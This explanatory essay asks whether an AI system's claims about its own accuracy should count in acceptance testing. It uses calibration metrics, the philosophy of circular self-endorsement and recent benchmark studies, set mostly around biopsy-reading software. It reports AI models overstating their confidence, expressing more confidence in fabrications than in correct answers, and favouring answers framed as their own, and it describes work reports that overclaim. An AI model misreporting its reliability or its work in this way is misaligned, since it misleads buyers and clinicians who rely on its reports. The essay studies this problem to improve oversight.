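# Should an AI system's claims about its own reliability count in acceptance testing?

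## What is being asked, and what does an acceptance test decide?

Large language models, the AI systems that generate text and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer, can produce self-reports, which are statements about their own accuracy, competence or completed work. For example, a model can give a percentage for how likely its answer is to be correct, estimate whether it will manage a task, or report that it has finished one. Hospitals, armed forces, regulators and others who adopt AI where mistakes have serious consequences must decide how much weight, if any, to give self-reports alongside the results of tests that other people have run.

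Asking a system about its own reliability is attractive because it takes only one more prompt. A proper test needs ground truth, meaning correct answers established without relying on the system, and in a field like pathology experts have to spend hours producing them. But a system with poor judgement about its subject may have equally poor judgement about itself, and its self-report would then be wrong exactly where the buyer needs it.

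### Buying, approving and relying

In an acceptance test, the parties fix the pass criteria in advance, and the buyer accepts or refuses the system based on the result. Wallace and Cherniavsky (1990), in *Guide to Software Acceptance*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adopt the definition "formal testing conducted to determine whether a software system satisfies its acceptance criteria". The outcome can be rejection, partial acceptance or total acceptance, and the buyer is accountable for it even when someone else runs the tests. Wallace and Cherniavsky also note that the test at delivery is usually the buyer's last chance to examine the software and seek redress for its faults.

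Sometimes the criterion is a single number. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a paper on medical AI policy in smaller companies, gives the example of a diagnostic tool that must reach 95% accuracy before it enters clinical work. More often one number is too coarse. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software that reads prostate biopsies, recommends setting criteria for the intended workflow before the trial begins. A laboratory that wants the software to screen slides will care most about missed tumours, while one that wants help with grading has to watch for grades that are too high, so the same program could pass at one laboratory and fail at the other.

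Buying is only one of the decisions at stake. *Subpart 46.1* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs US government purchasing, defines acceptance of goods as the act by which the government assumes ownership of them. Permission to operate a system is a separate decision. The US Department of Justice's *Glossary* of system development terms defines accreditation as an authority's formal declaration that a system may operate in a particular security mode with prescribed safeguards. The US Air Force has long divided its testing in a similar way, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developmental testing checks an aircraft or weapon against the contract. Operational testing then checks whether ordinary crews can accomplish a mission with it under realistic conditions, and a system that passed developmental testing can still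 fail at this stage.

Operators decide whether to trust a single output later still, and they do so every day. A pathologist, for example, looks at one slide and the software's verdict on it, and has to act. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* describes the operator's problem as "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" If the software is right 95% of the time, it is wrong on about one slide in twenty, but the pathologist can't tell from that average which one. A self-report could be most useful here, but nobody has the ground truth to check it against.

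### What a system can state about itself

Suppose the laboratory's software can write sentences as well as grades. It might produce "I am 95% accurate on prostate biopsies." This is a general claim, about a whole class of cases, and the only way to check it is to draw a sample from that class and score the answers. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, put a claim of this type to the test across nine evaluations and twelve model configurations. They gave each model a description of a situation, asked how often it would behave in a certain way, and compared the reply with its measured behaviour. The average correlation was +0.04, next to nothing. Most of the nine evaluations concerned conduct, such as giving in to a user's pushback, but one concerned capability in different subjects. There the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with their results at +0.06, while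 the average score of the *other* models predicted those results at +0.83. A buyer who wanted to know a model's weak subjects would have learned more from its competitors' test results than from asking it. (The correlation shows whether a model can rank its strong and weak subjects. It does not show whether its overall figure is about right.)

A stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model attaches to one answer, as in "I am 90% sure that this slide shows carcinoma." A single case cannot confirm or refute it, because 90% claims should be wrong one time in ten. Testers can check such claims only by collecting many of them and seeing whether about 90% were right.

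A system makes a success forecast before the work is complete: "There is a 70% chance that I can grade these 200 slides to your standard." No answer exists yet for the percentage to describe. The forecast can help someone decide whether to start the job or to stop halfway.

The last kind is the work report, an account of what an agent did and achieved. "I have examined all 200 slides and flagged 14" is either true or false, and a log of which files the software opened may show which. A work report that goes beyond the evidence is an overclaim, and so is a general claim of 95% for a system that manages 85%.

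A manufacturer's brochure may give the same 95% figure, but this differs from a model's self-report because the manufacturer has a warranty to honour and a reputation to lose, while the model has neither. Buyers sometimes take a manufacturer's word for that reason. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 46.5*, for example, a contractor's certificate can replace inspection at the source if a defect would cost little or the contractor has a good record. If the manufacturer trained the model to output the brochure's figure, the model's answer adds no independent evidence to the brochure.

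Measured performance comes from comparing the system's outputs with ground truth. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to test AI tools on their own kind of patients and images, using data independent of the tool's development, to check whether actual performance matches the claimed performance. A brochure, the system's self-report and a local test might all give a figure of 95%, but only the local test's figure would be based on the hospital's own cases.

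### How to score a stated probability

Take $n$ answers. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_i$ be the confidence that the model states for it. Accuracy ignores the confidences altogether:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies $P(y=1\mid c=p)=p$ for every value $p$ that it uses, so that claims at 80% come out right 80% of the time. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by the number of answers:

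$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

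$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5 the signal runs backwards.

The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for stating $c$ is $p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$, where lower is better. The derivative with respect to $c$ is $2(c-p)$, so the expected score is lowest at $c=p$ and rises as $c$ moves away from $p$ in either direction.

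Now compare two models on ten questions. Model A gets eight right and attaches 80% to every answer. Model B also gets eight right, but attaches 95% to those eight and 20% to the two it gets wrong. Model A's Brier score is $(8\times0.2^2+2\times0.8^2)/10=0.16$. Model B's is $(8\times0.05^2+2\times0.2^2)/10=0.01$. With one bin for each confidence value the models use, the full scores are:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
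|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.01 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Model B is slightly miscalibrated, because its 95% answers were all right and its 20% answers all wrong, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones without error. A buyer who ranked the models on calibration error alone would choose A. B has the better (lower) Brier score, because the score reflects both properties. It equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating right from wrong, plus the unavoidable spread in the outcomes, which is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ here because each model is right 80% of the time. The score is $0-0+0.16=0.16$ for A and $0.01-0.16+0.16=0.01$ for B.

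The difference matters when the laboratory uses confidence gating, which lets the software act alone when its confidence is high and sends the other cases to a person. With Model A, any threshold lets through either all ten answers, including the two errors, or none. With Model B, any threshold between 20% and 95% lets through the eight right answers and holds back the two wrong ones. Average confidence is 80% for both models, so the general claim "I am 80% accurate" would be correct from either, but it doesn't show whether a model's confidence in single answers helps separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

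Ten answers are far too few for a real judgement, but the same split appears in real data. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 items each and asked whether they would keep or withdraw each answer, and whether they would bet on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94.3% of the items right, but it kept nearly every answer, so its AUROC was 0.522, barely above chance. DeepSeek V3.2 was less accurate, at 88.5%, but its confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.651.

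### Three answers to the title question

One answer is that self-reports never count. A buyer who holds this view scores Model B's answers, finds 80% right and ignores the model's own percentages. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, come closest to defending this view, though they are writing about all machine output, not self-reports in particular. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that to assert something is to accept responsibility for it. Others may demand the speaker's reasons and may blame the speaker for carelessness. Machines cannot bear responsibility, so on this account they assert nothing, and their output alone gives nobody a reason to believe or act. Brandom's example is a parrot that reliably squawks "that is red" at red things. Like an instrument reading, the squawk needs a human to vouch for it.

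One could object to Sparrow and Flenady that a thermometer's readings are good evidence even though nobody holds the thermometer responsible for them. They can answer that somebody has vouched for the thermometer. But they also allow that a person of sound judgement may vouch for a machine after observing its reliability over time, so they seem to disagree only slightly with a buyer who tests an AI system's self-reports and then uses them.

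Empirical evidence supports the same refusal. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of open models expressed more confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers. The area under the curve was between 0.28 and 0.36, so choosing the more confident of a right and a wrong answer would have been worse than chance. This evidence counts most strongly against *untested* self-reports, because someone who had measured the inversion and had reason to expect it to persist could treat higher confidence as a sign of error.

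On this view, self-reports count only once they have themselves passed a test. Cacioli advises, "Screen before you deploy." *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions against presenting high stated confidence as a calibrated probability without validation for the specific task and setting. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) made a related proposal for the much harder case of consciousness. They suggested training models on questions about themselves that have known answers, then assessing how far to trust the resulting self-reports.

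Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) make the broadest statement in their position paper *The Open-Box Fallacy*, arguing that "deployment authority should rest on calibrated verification of a specific use". They would allow a deployment only if it is limited to a domain, independently checkable, monitored, accountable, contestable and revocable. They argue against people who would withhold approval until someone can explain a model's inner workings. They do not discuss a model's statements about itself, and they do not use "calibrated" in its statistical sense. But their main premise, that capability is uneven across neighbouring tasks, seems to apply to confidence too. In Cacioli's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.965 on one group of tasks and 0.485 on another. If so, a test of self-reports would approve them only for the tasks it covered.

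*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) argues for a stricter standard. It holds that reliability describes a class of cases and doesn't justify the verdict in any particular one, so a machine's flat assertion on a high-stakes public matter needs a certificate that people can inspect and challenge. A record of being right 95% of the time would not be enough. Much of medicine would struggle to meet this standard, since a blood test's authority also rests on its error rate.

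The remaining answer is that a self-report is itself evidence and should be believed unless there is a reason to doubt it. Nobody seems to have defended this in print for language models. The closest argument concerns the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used to prove the four colour theorem in 1977, which checked 1,834 graphs, too many for any human to verify by hand. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) explains that the philosopher Tyler Burge held that the two mathematicians could accept the printout without first establishing that computers are reliable. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma does not test her memory before using the lemma, and Burge thought the program could be trusted in the same way. Duede and Davey agree, but only because Appel and Haken understood exactly what their program was doing. They do not extend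 this default to neural networks, because nobody can follow the procedure a network uses. Trust in a network's output has to rest instead on a track record or on a separate checker that people do understand.

Two other works make weaker claims than this answer does, though they may seem to support it. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2026) argues that AI testimony about inner states deserves a fair hearing, but says explicitly that a fair hearing need not lead to high credence. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how a developer might base a safety argument on the judgments of AI advisors, but the developer must first show that the advisors are capable and trustworthy, and the advisors assess other systems.

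A buyer can also use self-reports to decide where to add checks, but not to skip any. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recommends using confidence to trigger outside verification and rejects it as evidence of truth. Under that rule, a slide that Model B rated at 20% would go to the pathologist at once, and one it rated at 95% would still get every check it was due. A needless alarm takes at most a few minutes of a specialist's time. But specialists are scarce, and if a model's errors tend to come with high confidence, the extra checks will go to the wrong slides.

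## When is a system's word about itself evidence at all?

A claim is evidence of reliability only if reliable systems make it more often than unreliable ones. Knowing that nearly all reliable systems make the claim isn't enough, because nearly all unreliable ones may make it too.

Suppose a laboratory is choosing among programs that read biopsies, and half of the candidates meet its specification. Call those programs good and the others bad. The buyer picks one program and asks whether it meets the specification, and the program answers yes. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it is good:

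$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{yes})=\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})+P(\text{yes}\mid\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})}$$

Suppose a buyer thinks a program is 50% likely to be good, and 95% of good programs answer yes when asked if they are reliable. If 90% of bad programs also answer yes, a yes raises the buyer's estimate only to $0.475/(0.475+0.45)$, or about 51%. If only 20% of bad programs answer yes, it raises the estimate to $0.475/(0.475+0.10)$, or about 83%.

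The likelihood ratio is the rate for good programs divided by the rate for bad ones, about 1.06 in the first case and 4.75 in the second. The buyer multiplies the prior odds that a program is good by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If good programs are rare, even a fairly high ratio can leave the buyer unconvinced. When only one candidate in ten meets the specification, a ratio of 4.75 raises the probability from 10% to about 35%.

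A "no" can be more informative than a "yes". In the first case, 5% of good programs and 10% of bad ones answer no, so a no lowers the buyer's estimate that the program is good from 50% to 33%, while a yes raises it by only about one percentage point. A buyer might therefore sensibly ignore a program's claim to be reliable but still take into account its report that it is not.

Measuring these rates requires scoring programs against ground truth as well as asking them. A tester might score 40 programs, find that 20 are good and 20 are bad, and count how many in each group answer yes. The counts help with a forty-first program only if it resembles the first 40. If developers learn that a yes wins contracts, they may train their programs to say yes, and the rate for bad programs will rise (a later section covers why models overclaim). If the buyer tests the forty-first program thoroughly on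 the laboratory's own slides, the program's answer adds very little.

### Checking a source against itself

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote in 1785 that when a man's honesty is in doubt, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man would call himself honest whether he was or not. His answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. Reid used the example against Descartes, who had tried to prove by reasoning that human reasoning can be trusted.

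Circular reasoning is sometimes harder to see. In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver named Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is accurate, though she has no reason to think so. One day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge reading matches her belief and concludes that the reading was accurate. She does the same on later days without ever checking the tank, and ends up believing that the gauge has a perfect record and must be reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

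Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, asks where Roxanne's reasoning goes wrong. If the gauge had five possible readings and gave them at random, it would be right ten days running with probability $(1/5)^{10}$, about one in ten million. So if Roxanne were entitled to believe each day's reading, she would have overwhelming evidence that the gauge is reliable. She plainly has no such evidence, so Barnett concludes that she was never entitled to believe the readings, because she had no prior reason to think the gauge reliable.

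A tester would repeat Roxanne's mistake by scoring a program's biopsy grades against an answer key the same program had written. If the program gave the same grades both times, it would score 100%, however many of them were wrong.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond fuel gauges. Many theories of knowledge allow a source, such as eyesight, to give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Cohen objected that any such theory would let people use the source's own output to learn that it is reliable, which makes that knowledge too easy to get. In a later paper on bootstrapping, Cohen adds that the problem takes essentially the same form whether a theory bases justification on evidence or on reliability.

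If we always required proof that a source is reliable before trusting it, without exception, nobody could know anything. The proof would have to come from some source, which would then need its own proof, and so on.

### Do the replies help a buyer?

To avoid that result, several philosophers accept some circular support. William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers sense perception. To check whether you saw a goldfinch, I have to look for myself, look at a photograph, or read an instrument, all of which require the senses. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use the source itself. He argues that perception's track record can still justify the belief that perception is reliable, provided we can be justified in believing what we see without first proving that our eyes work. Markie (2005), in *Easy Knowledge*, also argues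 that we can know things through a source before we have proved it reliable.

This allowance is hard to extend to an AI system on trial, because the system is not a basic source. A laboratory can compare the system's grades with those of several pathologists, or follow patients to see which tumours grew. Alston also concedes that a circular argument can't rationally persuade someone who doubts its conclusion, since that person will doubt the premises too. A buyer running an acceptance test has to act as that doubter, whatever she privately expects. In later work quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston added that if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, its own record could be used to show it. An argument of this kind therefore can't separate the "sheep" from the "goats", as an acceptance test is meant to do. Lynch and Silva (2016) argue that even for the senses, accepting circular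 support has greater drawbacks than Alston thought.

Keith DeRose's 1992 reply, a defence of Descartes, is more useful to a buyer. He pointed out that a faculty used to assess itself might have given an unfavourable verdict, so a favourable one is not obviously worthless. A program asked whether it meets the specification could at least answer no, whereas Roxanne's procedure could never have counted against her gauge.

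A system's favourable answer about itself can be weak evidence. Barnett imagines an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor meets an islander who is equally likely to be either, asks whether he is a knight, and hears yes. Every knight gives this answer and so do half of the fools, so the probability that he is a knight rises from 1/2 to only 2/3. If the same islander had instead called a second islander a knight, the visitor could have been 3/4 confident that the second islander was one. A fool can be wrong about other people in either direction, but his only possible mistake about himself is to claim to be a knight, so his errors about himself always overstate his reliability, even if he has no vanity.

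Now suppose the islander is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave, where a knave always answers wrongly and so also claims to be a knight. After a yes, the probabilities are 40% for a knight, 40% for a knave and 20% for a fool, so the islander's expected accuracy is $0.4\times1+0.2\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.5$, the same as before he spoke. Barnett uses this case against DeRose because Descartes had worried about a demon that makes people reason wrongly, and the demon's victim would also find his own reasoning sound. Perfect knaves are unlikely among AI systems, but the open models that expressed more confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers come close.

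A buyer can get somewhat further by looking for contradictions. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that we would notice if our eyesight were *randomly* unreliable, because it would give us many inconsistent beliefs. Likewise, a program that guesses will probably grade the same slide differently on different days, and a tester can see this without knowing the correct grade. But this check will miss a program that makes the same mistake every time, because its answers will be consistent.

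### One defect, two errors

A system that has learned an error from its training data may also report high confidence in its wrong answers. Suppose the people who labelled a program's training slides mistook a rare carcinoma for harmless tissue. When shown this carcinoma, the program grades it benign and may well report 97% confidence, because what it learned from those labels shapes both the grade and the confidence. The confidence is therefore not an independent check on the grade.

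An independent check can catch far more errors than a program's check of its own work. Suppose the program misses 20 of every 200 tumours. A second reader who also misses one tumour in ten, but whose misses are unrelated to the program's, will catch about 18 of those 20. If the program checks its own work instead and overlooks the same tumours for the same reason, it will catch none of them, yet the laboratory will still record that every slide was read twice.

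The same difficulty arises when a buyer repeats a question, because the program will probably say yes again for whatever reason it said yes before. In the earlier example, where the likelihood ratio was 4.75, a buyer who gets two yeses should therefore stay near 83%. Multiplying by 4.75 twice would give 96%, but that would be right only if the second answer were independent of the first, given whether the program is good or bad.

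Reid described a human version of this. A mathematician who has just found a proof and checked it carefully should still hesitate, Reid thought, because the thrill of discovery may have made him overlook a false step. The excitement would explain both the error and the confidence. Reid's remedy was to give the proof to a competent friend. (The friend is a good check because he doesn't share the excitement. If both men had learned the same false lemma from the same teacher, he would be a worse one.)

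Stated confidence can still be useful when whatever causes an error also affects the confidence. A blurred slide, for example, may lead the program to give a wrong grade and also to report low confidence, which is a useful warning. With the mislabelled carcinoma, the cause of the error raised the confidence or left it high. One program can have both kinds of defect, and only measurement, which the next section covers, can show which has the larger effect.

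### Evidence about the system and evidence about a case

So far the buyer has mostly asked about the whole system. A self-report is much more likely to be useful as evidence about a single case.

Suppose testers have scored a program on 1,000 of the laboratory's slides. It graded 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, and it stated high confidence on 720 of the correct grades and 10 of the wrong ones. High confidence was eight times as common on correct grades (80%) as on wrong ones (10%). For the next slide of the same kind, the pathologist starts with a 90% chance that the program's grade is correct. If the program states high confidence, she can raise this to about 99%, since 720 of the 730 high-confidence grades were correct. If it doesn't, she should lower it to about 67%. If the program had stated high confidence equally often on correct and wrong grades, its confidence would have given her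 no reason to change the 90% estimate.

The likelihood-ratio test is the same as before, but the rates now come from one program reading many slides, whereas the earlier question required many programs. A laboratory can score 1,000 slides if experts have the time, but it will have much more trouble finding even 40 comparable programs of known quality.

A system's reports about individual cases are not evidence of its reliability unless someone checks them. Barnett gives an example, adapted from Jonathan Weisberg, of a man named Charles whose barometer is equally likely to be 95% reliable or perfect. When it reads "low", Charles should be 97.5% confident that the pressure is low, which is the average of the two possibilities. But suppose he treats the reading as certain, does the same for a hundred days, and concludes from this apparently flawless record that the barometer is perfect. He has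 no more reason to think so than he had on the first day, because he never compared the readings with anything else.

A laboratory would make Charles's mistake if it averaged the program's stated confidence over its first 10,000 slides in service and reported the result as the program's current accuracy. The average would be a sound estimate only if confidence still matched correctness as it did in the test, and the laboratory can't establish that from the stated confidences alone. A sudden fall in the average could still be a good reason to investigate.

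### What about human experts?

Hospitals often believe a surgeon who says she can perform an operation, and almost always believe one who says she can't. It may seem unfair not to treat an AI system's claims about its own competence the same way.

But the hospital has more than the surgeon's word to go on. Other surgeons have examined her and watched her operate, and the hospital has her record. From long experience of surgeons with similar training, it also knows roughly how often they are right when they say they can manage. If a stranger claimed to be a surgeon, the hospital would check his background before letting him treat a patient. Examinations are also useful because people may overrate their own abilities. Barnett sets this bias aside to show that self-endorsement can be weak evidence even without it.

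The examiners are experts too, and somebody had to vouch for them. Cohen's problem leads to this regress, but in practice it soon ends, because people eventually see whether the patient recovers or the tumour turns up. They accept having to rely on their eyes for this because they have nothing more basic to check them against, but they can check the software against what they see.

An examination probably also supports broader conclusions about a person than about a model. A surgeon who has shown that she can remove one kind of tumour and knows her limits with it is likely to have some sense of her limits with a similar kind. If AI capability is as uneven across neighbouring tasks as Konrad and colleagues argue, a model's record of accurate self-assessment on prostate biopsies would give a hospital much weaker evidence than the surgeon's record does that its self-assessment on breast biopsies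 is accurate too.

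## How well does stated confidence match accuracy in current models?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that the leading models of the time were reasonably well calibrated when they answered questions, according to the summary in Oliveira's *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026). Research from 2025 and 2026 supports a weaker claim. The better models' stated confidence helps predict which answers are right, but it tends to be too high on hard questions, and the figures vary considerably with the choice of questions and how the tester asks.

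### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

ConfidenceBench, released in July 2026, consists of 200 multiple-choice questions that its makers keep private so that models can't train on them. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the questions to 15 models three times each. Fifty questions describe physical scenes, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom. Fifty are calculations with several steps, and fifty ask for a particular word from a well-known book. The last fifty are "unknowable", such as one about the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. The models had to pick one of four options and give a probability from 0 to 100 that their answer was correct. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess.

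Here are some of the results. The last column shows the Brier score each model would have had if its stated confidence on every question had equaled its overall accuracy, as Model A's did in the earlier example.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
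| One human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the best Brier score. Gemini was right more often, which improves its Brier score. It would have scored 0.143 by stating 83% confidence every time, and its actual confidences improved on this by 0.040. Opus would have scored worse with a constant confidence, but its actual confidences improved its score by 0.079, about twice as much. The most accurate model is not necessarily the best calibrated, since accuracy doesn't depend on stated confidence.

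ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Opus first on the unrounded Brier score, but both models' scores varied by more than that difference from run to run. The calibration errors are better support for their ranking. On a smoothed version of ECE, which doesn't depend on where the tester draws the bins, Opus had an error of 0.059 and Gemini 0.115.

The human tester was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. They got fewer questions right than either leading model but made up for it with confidence that better matched their accuracy. One person can't represent people in general, and a pathologist judging her own slides might do better or worse.

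Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what someone would get by guessing at random and saying "25%" each time. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model that is right half the time and always says "50%" is perfectly calibrated and right twice as often as the guesser, yet it scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five, but its stated confidences still scored better than if it had given its average accuracy every time. Those of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not. Flash-Lite nearly always stated either about 25% or something between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence, so a buyer would have done better to rely on its average accuracy than on its percentages.

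Flash-Lite was also one of the newest Google models in the test, so a recent release date is no guarantee of good calibration. Size and effort were better guides. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting against 0.117 at the standard one. (The high setting, at 0.121, brought no further gain.)

Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 all came out after ConfidenceBench. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's progress to fewer hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. However, a model can make fewer errors and still express just as much confidence in the ones it makes.

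### One model, two sets of questions

Oliveira tested eight models on several short tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy on one task than on another. On 24 questions with numerical answers, such as how many subway stations New York has, its confidence tracked its accuracy about as well as any model's, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (0 would mean no relationship). On twelve factual questions, it stated 100% confidence in eleven answers and 95% in one. The scoring program marked eight of the twelve correct, including the 95% answer, which was about when the Library of Alexandria burned.

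A laboratory that sent cases to a person only when Flash's confidence fell below 80% would have sent none of these. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Next had a similar problem, each giving the same confidence for all twelve questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the same questions, averaging about 92% confidence on its right answers and 79% on its wrong ones.

The test had only twelve questions, and two correct answers were marked wrong. Flash named "Robert B. Laughlin" among the winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in physics, but the program rejected this because its answer key had no middle initial. It also rejected "Lord Ismay" as NATO's first secretary-general because the key listed "Hastings Ismay". Correcting these two errors gives Flash ten right answers out of twelve and cuts the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from 33 percentage points to 16, so faulty marking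 caused about half of its apparent overconfidence. Errors in an answer key usually make a confident model look more overconfident than it is, which is a reason to have someone check the high-confidence "errors" before trusting the total.

Even after the correction, Flash reported 100% confidence in both of its remaining wrong answers. The numerical questions used a confidence scale of 1 to 10 and the factual ones a scale of 0 to 100, which may have caused some of the difference between the two tasks. The correlation on the 24 questions is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.80. Oliveira calls the whole instrument exploratory.

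### Hard questions and easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and thousands of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, getting only 59% right. But they did very well on science trivia and on reading questions from a college entrance exam, where all except the smallest were underconfident.

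People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have known since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. The most likely explanation is that confidence is only loosely connected to accuracy, so it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier. In the extreme case, a model that reports 80% confidence in every answer is overconfident on question sets where it gets fewer than 80% right and underconfident on those where it gets more.

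Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes, because law problems and science trivia also differ in other ways. The test gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US actuarial tables supply the real probability. For guesses within one year, the models stated a probability of 34% on average, while the real probability was just under 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the real probability was 92%.

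LifeEval also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary chat models. Their guesses were almost equally accurate, with 54.2% of the reasoning models' guesses and 52.8% of the chat models' expected to fall within the stated range. But average stated confidence was 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 was the most overconfident, with stated confidence of 80% and accuracy of 53%.

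This is encouraging, since the leading models now reason before they answer. But the problem is unusually tidy, and the models may have seen the actuarial tables in training. The tester also gives the model the facts that determine the difficulty, whereas a model reading a slide would have to judge the difficulty from the slide itself.

An acceptance test can also miss the hard-easy effect. Suppose half of a laboratory's slides are easy, and its program grades 90% of those correctly but only 50% of the hard ones. If the program reports 70% confidence on every slide, its calibration error over the whole set is zero. But its confidence is 20 points too high on the hard slides, where the pathologist most needs a warning. The laboratory would see this only if it scored the easy and hard slides separately.

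Subject matter has a similar effect. Nearly all the models in ConfidenceBench were well calibrated on the calculations, while most of Flash-Lite's overconfidence came from the physical scenes and the word lookups. The stronger models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They treated their answers as guesses and gave 25% confidence, as the prompt suggested, but were right considerably more often than that, perhaps because some of the options gave the answer away. Underconfidence is harmless in most uses, though a laboratory using an underconfident program would send a pathologist more slides than it needed to.

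### How the tester asks

Usually, the model writes an answer and a single percentage for its confidence in it. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) points out that this lets the model concentrate on the answer it already prefers. The alternative is to make it divide 100% among all the candidate answers, so that raising its confidence in one means lowering its confidence in others. ConfidenceBench used the single percentage, while Michael and colleagues asked for the full division on their multiple-choice questions, so the two sets of overconfidence figures are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

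A third method shows that a model's stated confidences can be inconsistent with each other. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models for their confidence in each option of four-option multiple-choice questions, one option at a time. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

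The main experiment changed only who seemed to have given the answer. The option appeared in the conversation either as the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. On average, the models stated 18 percentage points more confidence when the answer appeared to be their own. When they chose from phrases running from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same tendency, with differences of 11 and 22 points.

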